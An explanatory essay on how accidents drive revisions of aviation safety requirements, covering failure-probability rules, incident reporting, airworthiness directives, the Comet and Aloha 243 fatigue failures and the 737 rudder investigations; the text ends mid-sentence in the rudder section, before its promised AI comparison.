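# How accidents change safety requirements in aviation and other safety-critical engineering, and whether the same method can work for advanced AI

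## How an airliner's safety requirements are written and revised

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark dropped suddenly without any command from its pilots. It made an emergency landing, and several people went to hospital (The National, 2025). Four weeks later, Airbus asked airlines to change software or hardware on around 6,000 jets of the same A320 family, and the European regulator set a November 30 deadline for the work (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, 2025).

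A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or must never do. Engineers design the system to meet it, and a regulator uses it to decide whether to approve the system. Commercial aviation handles most serious failures in service in roughly the same way. Specialists find the cause, a requirement changes, and the change goes to every aircraft in use, including the thousands that never showed the fault. This sequence, the revision cycle, differs from ordinary repair, which returns one aircraft to the condition in its drawings without changing the drawings.

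Four parties are involved in writing and revising an airliner's safety requirements. The manufacturer designs the aircraft, shows the regulator that the design is safe, and usually proposes the fix when something goes wrong. The airline flies and maintains the aircraft, reports faults and carries out the changes. The regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), writes the requirements, approves designs and issues binding orders. An independent investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), determines why an accident happened and recommends changes. These roles depend on who knows the aircraft best as well as who has authority. *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), a National Research Council study of the FAA's certification service, argues that airlines and manufacturers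 know their aircraft far better than the FAA does. It recommends that industry collect and analyze the safety data, with the FAA overseeing the process and making fixes mandatory.

### The type certificate

Before aircraft of a new design may carry passengers, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, a regulator's approval of the design. The textbook *Airworthiness* defines it as a document in which the authority states that the applicant has shown the design meets all applicable requirements. The type certificate does not authorize flight, so each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The factory needs a production certificate, for which the manufacturer applies early in the seven-phase process described in the FAA's *How it Works*.

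Several thousand aircraft may share one approved design, so a design flaw is present in all of them, and a single correction can be applied to them all.

A manufacturer that alters an approved design can sometimes apply for an amended or supplemental certificate instead of a new one. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* includes both options. For example, the Boeing 737 MAX received an amended version of the previous 737 generation's certificate. Some manufacturers' employees also perform FAA functions on the agency's behalf, so the FAA does not check all the evidence itself. According to the FAA, current policy requires their companies to report and investigate any interference with these employees.

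### The rule on system failures

The central requirement for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It is in Part 25, which holds the standards for large transport aircraft, and it covers nearly any equipment on board. A neighboring section extends it to ovens and coffee makers.

An early version of the requirement appears in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022). Manufacturers had to design systems "to prevent hazards to the airplane if they malfunction or fail", but the wording gave engineers no scale for judging whether a system was safe enough. The present text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), ranks failure conditions by their effects and ties each rank to a likelihood. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase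 of flight and the weather. The same broken part can therefore cause a mild condition in cruise and a severe one just after takeoff.

The law uses only words such as "remote" for these ranks. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the matching numbers.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
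| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort, a little more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress and possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
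| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

Regulators have disagreed about the boundary between hazardous and catastrophic failures. During the 2024 revision, Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, wanted to class any failure that causes a death as catastrophic. The FAA declined because its own earlier findings, industry practice and the European definition all allowed a small number of deaths in the hazardous class.

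The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all such failures. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed there were no more than a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, one in a billion hours.

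A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 15 million flight hours a year. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour should then occur about once in 67 years. If such failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the expected number over 30 years is 0.45, and the chance of at least one is about 36 percent. If the aircraft had a hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number would be three catastrophes every two years. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion figure because designs that combine it with engineering judgment and fail-safe principles have had an acceptable record in service, and does not treat it as a target for accident rates.

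Fail-safe design is the older idea, and it does not depend on probability. The manufacturer must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, and must show that no such failure would be catastrophic. Calculating that a part has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing does not normally exempt it from this requirement.

Nobody can verify the one-in-a-billion figure by flying, because the example fleet would need 67 years to produce one expected event, and regulators must approve the design before the fleet exists. The figure therefore has to come from analysis. Service experience, the record of how a design has behaved in real use, could refute the figure in a day, and it takes precedence over the analysis when they conflict. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer that calculates one in a billion has still not complied if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

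### The system safety assessment

The manufacturer makes its case in a system safety assessment, an analysis of how a system can fail, how likely each failure is and how bad its effects are. In the FAA's outline, engineers first define the system, its functions and its connections to other systems. For each function, they then work out what would happen if it stopped or worked incorrectly. They list the resulting failure conditions and give each a class from the table. The class determines how much further analysis a condition needs. A minor condition needs little more than an appraisal of the design and its installation, while a catastrophic one usually needs a detailed quantitative analysis.

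In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers assume that a part has broken and trace the consequences up to the whole aircraft. To build a fault tree, they start from a catastrophe and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities of those failures is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also look for a common cause, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, that could disable two supposedly separate systems at once.

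An example in the FAA's guidance shows how the probabilities are calculated and why a low combined probability is not always enough. One part fails at a rate of four per million hours, and the failure is latent, meaning that nothing alerts the crew to it. With 1,000 hours between checks, the calculation puts the chance that the part has already failed at 4 in 1,000. A second part, whose failure on top of the first would be catastrophic, has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. The combined probability is one in a billion. The design still does not comply, because since 2024 the probability of the latent failure alone may not exceed 1 in 1,000 in a pairing of this kind. Checking the first part every 250 hours would just meet that limit.

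The results create duties for maintenance staff and flight crews. If the calculation relies on a check at a fixed interval, that check can become a mandatory maintenance task. If it relies on an action by the crew, that action goes into the flight manual.

Software mistakes and human mistakes fit badly into this scheme. Engineers cannot test every state of a complex, interconnected system, so the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and confirming that the design meets them, with more rigor where a malfunction would do more harm. The agency also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to pilots' errors. If specialists judge that a crew would recognize the warning and could respond without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the crew will respond. In complex situations, the specialists may need to confirm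 that judgment in a simulator or in flight.

### Reports from service

The safety assessment makes predictions about the aircraft in service, and the first sign that one is wrong is usually a report. An accident kills or seriously injures someone, or badly damages the aircraft. An incident endangers safety without causing such harm, and a near miss is an incident that almost became an accident. US manufacturers must report to the FAA any defect that meets criteria in the regulations. Airlines, pilots and mechanics submit many of the other reports, often voluntarily.

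People report their own mistakes more readily if the reports cannot be used against them. The best-known system for such reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with FAA funding. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends an account of what went wrong to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's analysts read the account and may call the writer for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, return the identifying strip of the form to the writer, and put the anonymous text in a public database. If an account reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can correct it.

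An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. A person who broke a rule inadvertently can also avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they filed a report within ten days, provided that the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. The violation may still go on record.

Voluntary reports are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring how often a problem occurs. The National Research Council committee pointed out that a sudden cluster of complaints about one component may mean a new defect, or only that one airline has started reporting an old one. The committee counted more than 80 large databases of aviation safety data around the world and found none of them fully satisfactory.

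### The investigation and the recommendation

The country where an accident or serious incident happens normally leads the investigation under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may take part. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country with a special interest, such as having many citizens on board, may send an expert, who can visit the scene and receives the final report.

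The sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. The scope of the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes explicit that blame and liability belong in separate proceedings. A practical reason for the separation is that investigators need wreckage, recordings, design data and frank testimony from the companies and people who may have made the mistake. The journal article *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* argues that the no-blame principle and investigators' independence together give them the chance to review crucial evidence.

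In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, in the 1970s. An investigator inside the same department could not easily conclude that the regulator had written a bad rule or approved a bad design. If the NTSB could issue orders, it would have a conflict of interest again, since it would sooner or later have to investigate an accident that involved one of them. The FAA also has to settle questions that the NTSB can leave open, such as what a change costs and whether it agrees with foreign rules. The Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days, and it may refuse if it gives its reasons.

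A safety rule can come long after the recommendation behind it and require less. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that an airliner be able to land safely after a flight control jams at any possible deflection, including full deflection, unless the manufacturer can show that such a jam is extremely improbable. The FAA responded with its August 2024 rule, which requires manufacturers to consider jams only at "normally encountered" positions.

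### The airworthiness directive

The regulator can act before the final report is published. In its account of the 737 MAX review, the FAA (2020) described the steps it takes when it receives a report of a problem. Specialists judge how urgent the problem is, then estimate the risk to the whole fleet and to an individual aircraft if it is not corrected. If the risk exceeds the agency's guidelines, they calculate how soon the problem must be corrected. The manufacturer typically proposes a fix, which a board of experts accepts, rejects or revises. Staff may skip steps when necessary. If a permanent fix will take a long time to design, the agency can order an interim action, such as a new crew procedure.

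The order is an airworthiness directive, a legally binding instruction to inspect, modify or limit every aircraft of a design. To issue one under Part 39 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, *Airworthiness Directives* (eCFR, 2002), the FAA must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. An operator that has not complied commits a violation each time it flies the aircraft. The operator may propose another way to reach an acceptable level of safety and use it once an FAA manager approves.

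A directive that the FAA published on November 27, 2026, began with reports from airlines flying A320-family jets. Their engines had stalled on the ground in freezing fog, as pilots accelerated to takeoff thrust or during takeoff. In March 2026 the FAA had ordered a change to those jets' flight manuals to address a surge in both engines at a critical moment. The BD-500, better known as the Airbus A220, has a different engine of similar design from the same maker, Pratt & Whitney. Transport Canada could not rule out the same problem on that aircraft, including the shutdown of both engines, and issued its own directive on October 21. The FAA followed with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2026), which forbids takeoff in freezing fog when visibility is below 150 meters.

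The Canadian regulator acted first because Canada is the state of design, the country responsible for approving the design and for warning others about problems with it. Each country is responsible for the aircraft on its own register, so the FAA had to issue its own order for American aircraft. The FAA also added a requirement that the prohibition appear in a specific section of the manual.

The FAA issued the BD-500 order because the aircraft's engine is similar to one on another aircraft, where all the reported stalls occurred. The order restricts what the crew may do and leaves the engine unchanged. The FAA found the risk serious enough to act before hearing from the public, so the order takes effect on December 14, 2026, while comments remain open until January 11, 2027. The slower route begins with a published proposal, such as EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), on which anyone interested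 could comment before the agency replaced its emergency order for the A320.

### Rules for later designs, and the method of assessment

A directive revises the requirements for one fleet. A failure can also lead the regulator to change the general rules, which apply to designs submitted for approval later, or the method manufacturers use to assess any design. These changes are slower. The National Research Council committee observed that most aircraft due to fly in the following ten years already existed or would follow designs already approved, so a better rule for new designs would do little for most passengers in that time. It also found that better rules had often come from lessons learned from aircraft in service. Yet in 1997 the FAA's certification service spent 53 percent of its budget on certification and 35 percent on the safety of aircraft already approved, although it ranked certification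 lower.

The FAA took more than two decades to revise section 25.1309. Accidents and incidents had shown that the rules allowed it to approve an aircraft in which a latent failure, combined with one other failure, could be catastrophic. In the 1990s, working groups studied parts of the problem and recommended inconsistent criteria. The FAA set up another group in 2006 to reconcile them, and that group reported in 2010. EASA adopted the result in January 2020. The FAA published its proposal in December 2022 and the final rule, which included the 1-in-1,000 limit on latent failures, in August 2024.

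For a design with novel features that the general rules do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions for that design alone. For more than twenty years it wrote them for control systems that change the loads on an aircraft's structure, and in 2024 it turned those conditions into a general rule.

Regulators can revise what they accept as a good argument that a design is safe. After a battery fire in a Boeing 787, the NTSB recommended in 2014 that FAA engineers receive guidance and training on checking the assumptions, data and techniques behind assessments of new technology. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should identify and justify their assumptions, and build extra margin into the analysis or the design where they cannot validate a critical one. The guidance also carries out Congress's instruction, in a 2020 law, to press manufacturers for clear documentation of failure modes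 and of how quickly pilots respond to them. A manufacturer may still propose another method of showing compliance. The FAA kept the probability figures used for Concorde, and most of the changes concern the assumptions that go into them.

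## Metal fatigue: the Comet crashes of 1954 and Aloha Airlines Flight 243

A metal part that easily carries a load once may break if the same load comes and goes thousands of times. Engineers call this fatigue. The higher the stress in the metal, the fewer repetitions it survives. An airliner's cabin goes through one repetition, or cycle, on every flight, because its skin stretches as the pressure inside rises above the pressure outside and relaxes during descent. Steel can usually bear a small enough repeated load indefinitely, but the aluminum alloys used in most airliner cabins generally cannot.

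Regulators rewrote fatigue requirements several times between the 1950s and 2010, usually after an accident. The accident usually showed that engineers had been wrong about something they had tested.

### The two Comets

The British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service on May 2, 1952. Its engines were economical only at high altitude, so it cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The pressure difference across its cabin wall was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual.

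On January 10, 1954, a Comet of the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), registered G-ALYP, broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea off Elba. All 35 people on board died. BOAC suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer de Havilland, and the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's technical requirements for aircraft, listed every cause it could imagine. The committee considered fatigue in the wing but had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, because de Havilland had already pressurized a section of cabin 18,000 times. It thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made many modifications, and the Comets went back into service on March 23.

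Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, also near the top of its climb out of Rome, killing all 21 people on board. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. The whole fleet had been modified after the Elba crash, before anyone knew its cause, and none of the modifications addressed it.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, took over the technical investigation. The Naples aircraft lay under about 3,300 feet of water, too deep for salvage. The Elba wreckage lay at 420 to 600 feet, and the Royal Navy searched for it with underwater television cameras, which nobody had used for this purpose before. By the end of August the Navy had recovered about 70 percent of the Elba aircraft by weight.

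### The water tank at Farnborough

On April 18 the laboratory's director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete Comet cabin under repeated pressure. According to the report of the court of inquiry, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), a cabin bursting under air pressure would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. Engineers used water instead, because it barely compresses and a cabin full of it splits with much less violence. They submerged the cabin of another BOAC Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank, so that the water outside balanced the weight of the water inside. They repeatedly pumped extra water in and let it out to simulate flights, and bent the wings to simulate gusts. About every 1,000 simulated flights they raised the pressure to a third above normal.

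G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurized flights before the test. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, argued that if Comet cabins lasted about 3,000 flights on average, two were unlikely to have failed at around 1,000. Percy Walker, who led Farnborough's work on structures, pointed out that nominally identical structures vary widely in how long they last. Experience suggested that the longest-lived would survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived, while the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three. Walker also estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank equaled about 2,500 in service, because the test left out engine vibration and the loads of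 takeoff and landing. Tye could suggest no other cause, and he agreed that fatigue would be the most probable one if investigators ruled out the rest. The court adopted that reasoning.

The wreckage gave more direct evidence. Investigators dropped wooden scale models from a balloon to see how the pieces of a broken Comet would fall, and later extended the search back along the flight path toward Rome. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof that showed signs of fatigue. Paint marks showed that fragments of the cabin had struck the wings while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first. The court concluded that fatigue of the pressure cabin had caused the Elba crash. For the Naples crash, where there was almost no wreckage, the laboratory said only that the same explanation appeared to apply.

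### Why the earlier tests had misled

De Havilland had tested the Comet more severely than required. The rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice that pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service.

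In June 1953, when Comets had been carrying passengers for a year, the Board proposed that manufacturers also test cabins under repeated loads. De Havilland took the front section it had used for its strength tests and pressurized it about 16,000 more times. A crack at a window corner ended the test after about 18,000 cycles in all, more than the roughly 10,000 flights the company expected a Comet to make in its life.

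The strength tests had changed the metal. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over a width of two or three inches. Farnborough used strain gauges to estimate the stress at the very edge as 43,000. De Havilland objected that, if this were right, the edge would have reached 86,000 in the test at double pressure, yet the test section had held, and the alloy breaks at about 65,000.

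The explanation was that aluminum alloy stretches before it breaks. At double pressure, the small, highly stressed areas at the corners stretched permanently, while the skin around them stayed elastic. When the pressure fell, that skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal, so the next normal pressurization produced much less stress there than in a new cabin. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, part of its collection of lessons from accidents, calls this cold-working. The 1953 test had measured the fatigue life of a cabin strengthened where the Comets in service would crack.

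The court called this a partial explanation, since nobody could prove it directly. Unlike a real cabin, the test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which may have altered the stress around them. De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the court he knew the earlier overpressure might have lengthened the section's life, but had thought the margin large enough to absorb the effect. The court considered this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time, and found nobody negligent.

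### Were square windows to blame?

The popular story is that the Comets crashed because their passenger windows were square. The sociologist John Downer tells a version of this story in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) and adds that aircraft have had oval windows ever since. The FAA also blames the "squarish" windows in its account.

The court found, however, that the first fracture in the Elba aircraft, G-ALYP, was beside one of two small windows in the cabin roof that covered radio antennas, and probably started at a bolt hole near a corner. The Science Museum holds the piece as *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. The museum describes G-ALYP as the second Comet to crash from fatigue, which would make the first the one that broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953. But the court saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian inquiry, which had blamed the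 storm.

The story has some basis in the tests. The aircraft in the tank failed at a cabin window set in an escape hatch. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962), which describes fatigue tests on another Comet cabin, still dealt mainly with window corners. But the court attributed the failure to high stress around all the cabin openings, which was enough for an ordinary imperfection such as a bolt hole to start a crack. Rounder windows alone would not have been an adequate fix. De Havilland undertook to thicken the skin as well as redesign the openings.

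### From safe life to damage tolerance

The new British requirement corrected the error in the test. From July 1956, a manufacturer had to do the repeated-loading test on a complete pressure cabin that had not been through earlier strength tests. The Air Registration Board also wanted at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests.

The accidents also weakened confidence in the Comet's design approach, known as safe life, in which engineers estimate how many flights a part can survive and replace or repair it before then. If the estimate is wrong, nothing else protects the aircraft. The alternative was fail-safe design, in which other parts can take over a broken part's load and barriers are included to stop or turn a growing crack. Boeing used it on the 707. In 1956, US rules began allowing manufacturers to use this approach instead of proving a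 safe life, by showing that a catastrophe was not probable after the fatigue failure, or obvious partial failure, of a single main structural element.

A fail-safe structure protects an aircraft for long only if somebody notices the first broken part. In May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter operated by Dan-Air lost half of its horizontal tail while approaching Lusaka, in Zambia. Fatigue had broken the tail's rear spar, and British investigators also blamed inadequate fail-safe design. The next year the FAA added damage tolerance to its rule on structural fatigue, section 25.571. Under this approach engineers assume that cracks will exist, calculate how quickly they grow and how much strength the structure retains, and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous. If a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can detect to a dangerous length, inspecting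 every 10,000 flights gives two chances to find it.

Aircraft designed before 1978 needed supplementary inspection programs on the same principle. The program for the Boeing 737 was due by November 1985. It covered only structure in which inspectors had to search for cracks, and left out the thin fuselage skin on the assumption that a serious crack there would open a small flap, let the air out safely and be obvious.

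### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 leveled off at 24,000 feet between the islands of Hawaii and Oahu, and 18 feet of the cabin's upper skin and structure tore away. The decompression swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, overboard to her death. Eight of the other 94 people on board were seriously injured. The pilots landed on Maui.

The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. Fatigue in a pressurized fuselage depends mainly on the number of flights. Boeing had pressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design goal of 75,000 flights, without a major crack. The aircraft had exceeded that goal by more than 14,000 flights.

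The failure began in a lap joint, where the edge of one skin panel overlaps the next by about three inches. On early 737s, the joint had three rows of rivets, but glue was meant to carry the pressure load across it. The glue had to stay at dry-ice temperature until shortly before use. Condensation, poor surface preparation and premature curing left some areas bonded weakly or not at all. Moisture got in and corroded the metal, which forced the panels farther apart, and Hawaii's salt air made the corrosion worse. The rivets then carried loads meant for the glue. The holes for the rivet heads went through the full thickness of the upper skin and left a sharp edge, where fatigue cracks started.

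Boeing expected metal strips called tear straps to stop any long crack and turn it, so that the skin would flap open. Engineers had tested this by dropping two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section to simulate broken parts thrown from an engine. The holes were shorter than the 40 inches the design allowed, and the skin flapped as expected. But each blade made one hole in sound metal, while on Flight 243 small cracks at many neighboring rivets joined so suddenly that the straps could not contain the tear. The older fatigue test could not have revealed the danger either, because its specimen was new, well bonded and dry.

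The FAA and industry revised the requirements in stages:

- In 1988 the FAA began a series of airworthiness directives on the 737's fuselage joints that continued until 2003. They required inspections and repairs. Corrosion-control programs also became mandatory.
- In 1998 it amended section 25.571. Manufacturers of new designs had to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the design service goal. Widespread fatigue damage is cracking at so many places that the structure can no longer carry the loads it must withstand.
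- In 2002 it ordered 737 operators to cut out and replace parts of the lap joints.
- In 2010 its rule on widespread fatigue damage extended the principle to existing airliners. Manufacturers had to set a limit, in flights or hours, on how long their evidence supported the maintenance program, and operators could not fly an aircraft beyond it without an approved extension.

The replacement order reflects a lesson in *Boeing 737-200*, the FAA's account of the accident. Searching thousands of similar rivets is tedious, and inspectors who never find a problem stop expecting to find one. If engineers know a structure has a fatigue problem, the FAA prefers a permanent repair to repeated inspection.

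### Could anyone have prevented it?

Downer uses Flight 243 to define an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a technical assumption proves wrong even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. A test cannot reproduce everything, so engineers use existing theory to choose which features of the real world matter. An error in the theory can therefore carry over into the test meant to check it. Boeing's engineers believed that the number of flights determined fatigue and that a broken engine blade would cause the largest tear, so they tested for those things. Downer concludes that some accidents are unavoidable, because nothing distinguishes the wrong belief from the many correct ones until the failure. He expects such accidents to be more common in innovative designs, to recur until someone finds the cause, and to teach engineers a great deal.

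The Comet fits this description well because it was a new kind of aircraft, the regulator shared the manufacturer's mistaken belief, and a second one crashed within three months of the first.

Flight 243 is a harder case for Downer. The NTSB's report, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance program to detect significant disbonding and fatigue damage. The NTSB also faulted Aloha's managers, and it faulted the FAA for not properly evaluating the program. Aloha had divided its heaviest inspection into 52 packages, some of them done overnight on aircraft needed the next morning. It scheduled that inspection by flight hours, although its aircraft made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed.

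There were also specific warnings. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing abandoned the design in 1972. In 1987 Boeing advised airlines to inspect all the lap joints for cracks. The FAA required this for only one pair, partly because of the work involved, and the joint that failed on Flight 243 was not in that pair. Aloha had inspected and repaired one joint of the pair on this aircraft, but investigators found cracks there that the required method should have detected. The airline also knew of a 7.5-inch crack on the same joint of another 737, according to the extract from the NTSB's report in *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*.

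Downer answers that US accident reports conventionally assign blame, that real maintenance always looks messier than official descriptions of it, and that Aloha said it had complied with the FAA's orders. The FAA's account partly supports him, because reports of cracks came in from the whole 737 fleet after the accident. The FAA also concludes that people knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand what they could lead to.

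Downer is right about the tear straps. Engineers had reasonable evidence that the skin would flap, and that belief made the cracks seem less urgent to Boeing, the FAA and Aloha. But this doesn't mean the accident was unavoidable. Inspectors who had competently followed Boeing's 1987 advice on every joint would probably have found the damage, whatever they believed about tear straps. Downer's argument is stronger as a reason not to rely on tests alone. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he credits aviation's safety largely to stable designs and long service experience.

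By December 1998 engineers understood how small cracks join up. That month a Delta Air Lines technician working on a Boeing 727 noticed by chance two cracks in its lower skin. When mechanics took the structure apart, they found a 20-inch crack that had formed from smaller ones at each fastener. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, fewer than its design goal of 60,000. Boeing had added an inspection of that area to its program in 1993. The FAA had made the inspection mandatory in June 1998, but its order allowed this aircraft another year and 3,000 flights before it was due.

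## The Boeing 737 rudder: a fault that took years to find

Investigators of the Comet and Aloha accidents had cracked metal to examine, but nobody ever found a visibly failed part in two Boeing 737s that crashed in the 1990s. The NTSB took eight years to explain the first crash. It concluded that the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right, had probably moved the opposite way from the pilots' command. Neither Boeing nor the FAA accepted this explanation as proven.

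Meanwhile, airlines kept flying aircraft with the same rudder system. By 1999 more than 3,000 737s were in use, and Boeing estimated that one took off every six seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*.

### United 585 and an open verdict

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines Flight 585 was about 1,000 feet above the ground, approaching Colorado Springs, when it rolled to the right and dived. It crashed within ten seconds, killing all 25 people on board.

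The aircraft's flight data recorder kept five measurements, which the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) lists as altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and whether a pilot was pressing the radio button. Investigators could see that the heading had swung to the right, but not whether the aircraft had first rolled or first yawed (swung its nose sideways). They had no record of the rudder or the pedals, and the hydraulic unit that moved the rudder was too badly damaged by fire for a full test.

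Investigators considered two main possible causes. One was a fault in the flight controls. Pilots had twice reported the rudder moving by itself in the week before the crash, and mechanics had replaced parts each time. The other was a rotor, a rolling tube of air that strong winds can form near mountains. It was very windy that day, and some witnesses had seen signs of a rotor. In December 1992, after 21 months, the NTSB reported that it could not find conclusive evidence for either.

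By then it had an important clue. In July 1992 a United captain checking the controls of another 737 on the ground found that the left rudder pedal stopped about a quarter of the way down. Tests of that aircraft's rudder unit showed that it could move the rudder in the wrong direction. But when investigators measured the corresponding parts from Flight 585, they found that its rudder could not have reversed in the same way. In January 1994 the FAA ordered regular leak tests of all the units and their eventual replacement with an improved version, but a second 737 crashed eight months later.

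### USAir 427

On September 8, 1994, USAir Flight 427 was at 6,000 feet in clear weather near Pittsburgh when it ran into the wake of a Boeing 727 about four miles ahead. It rolled left, dived and hit a hillside 28 seconds later. All 132 people on board died.

This recorder kept 13 measurements, two more than the rules required for a design of that age. They included the bank angle but not the positions of the control wheel, rudder pedals or rudder. To test whether the wake alone could have caused the crash, investigators flew a 737 through the smoke-marked wake of a 727 about 150 times. The test pilots recovered easily, and the wake usually pushed their aircraft out within a few seconds.

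Computer simulations showed that the heading could have changed as fast as it did only if the rudder had swung fully left and stayed there, and Boeing agreed. It was still unclear whether a pilot or a malfunction had moved the rudder.

The simulations and flight tests also exposed a danger that did not depend on the answer. The 737 has a crossover speed, below which the controls on the wings cannot stop the roll caused by a fully deflected rudder. Engineers had believed this speed was so low that the wings would stall first, but Flight 427, flying at 190 knots with its flaps slightly extended, was almost exactly at it. The FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* estimates that the wing controls could have overcome the rudder if the plane had been flying a few knots faster.

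Less than eight weeks later, a smaller airliner, an ATR-72, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, after rolling without a command from its pilots. Its recorder kept about 115 measurements. The NTSB could concentrate on the wing controls early in the investigation, and it issued urgent recommendations within days. The agency took four and a half years to finish its report on Flight 427.

### Eastwind 517

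The best new evidence came from a flight that landed safely. On June 9, 1996, the captain of Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 was flying a 737 by hand at about 4,000 feet near Richmond, Virginia, when he felt a bump on the right rudder pedal and the aircraft yawed and rolled to the right. He pressed hard on the left pedal, which felt stiffer than normal and would not go to the floor. He turned the control wheel left and added power on the right engine. Then he switched off the yaw damper, an automatic system that makes small rudder movements to smooth the ride, and a few seconds later the upset ended. The aircraft was flying at about 250 knots, well above its crossover speed.

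Investigators could now interview a crew and examine an undamaged rudder system. They found a misadjusted sensor in the yaw damper and a chafed wire that could have caused a short circuit. Either might have started the upset, but neither could fully explain it. The recorded motion required the rudder to move at least six degrees to the right, but the yaw damper could have moved it less than four, and the captain remembered pushing the rudder pedal the other way.

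Boeing proposed that a yaw damper fault had cleared itself, swinging the nose left, and that the captain had responded with the right pedal. The NTSB objected that the recorded headings showed no swing to the left, and that both pilots and the lead flight attendant remembered the aircraft yawing right at the start. But this flight data recorder tracked only 11 kinds of measurement, again not including the rudder's position, and the cockpit voice recorder had taped over the event.

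### The valve with two slides

Among large airliners with two engines on the wings, only the 737 had a rudder made of a single panel and moved by a single main hydraulic unit. Two separate hydraulic systems supplied the unit, so the rudder still worked if one system failed, but the fluid from both passed through the same valve.

The valve had two metal slides, one inside the other, in a fixed housing. Each normally moved no more than 0.045 inch from its center position, opening passages that sent fluid to either side of the piston that turned the rudder. The inner slide moved first, and the outer slide joined in when the pilots or the yaw damper demanded faster rudder movement than the inner slide could provide. Each slide was also meant to compensate if the other failed. For example, if the outer slide stuck in the position for left rudder, the inner slide could move the opposite way and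 cancel the flow.

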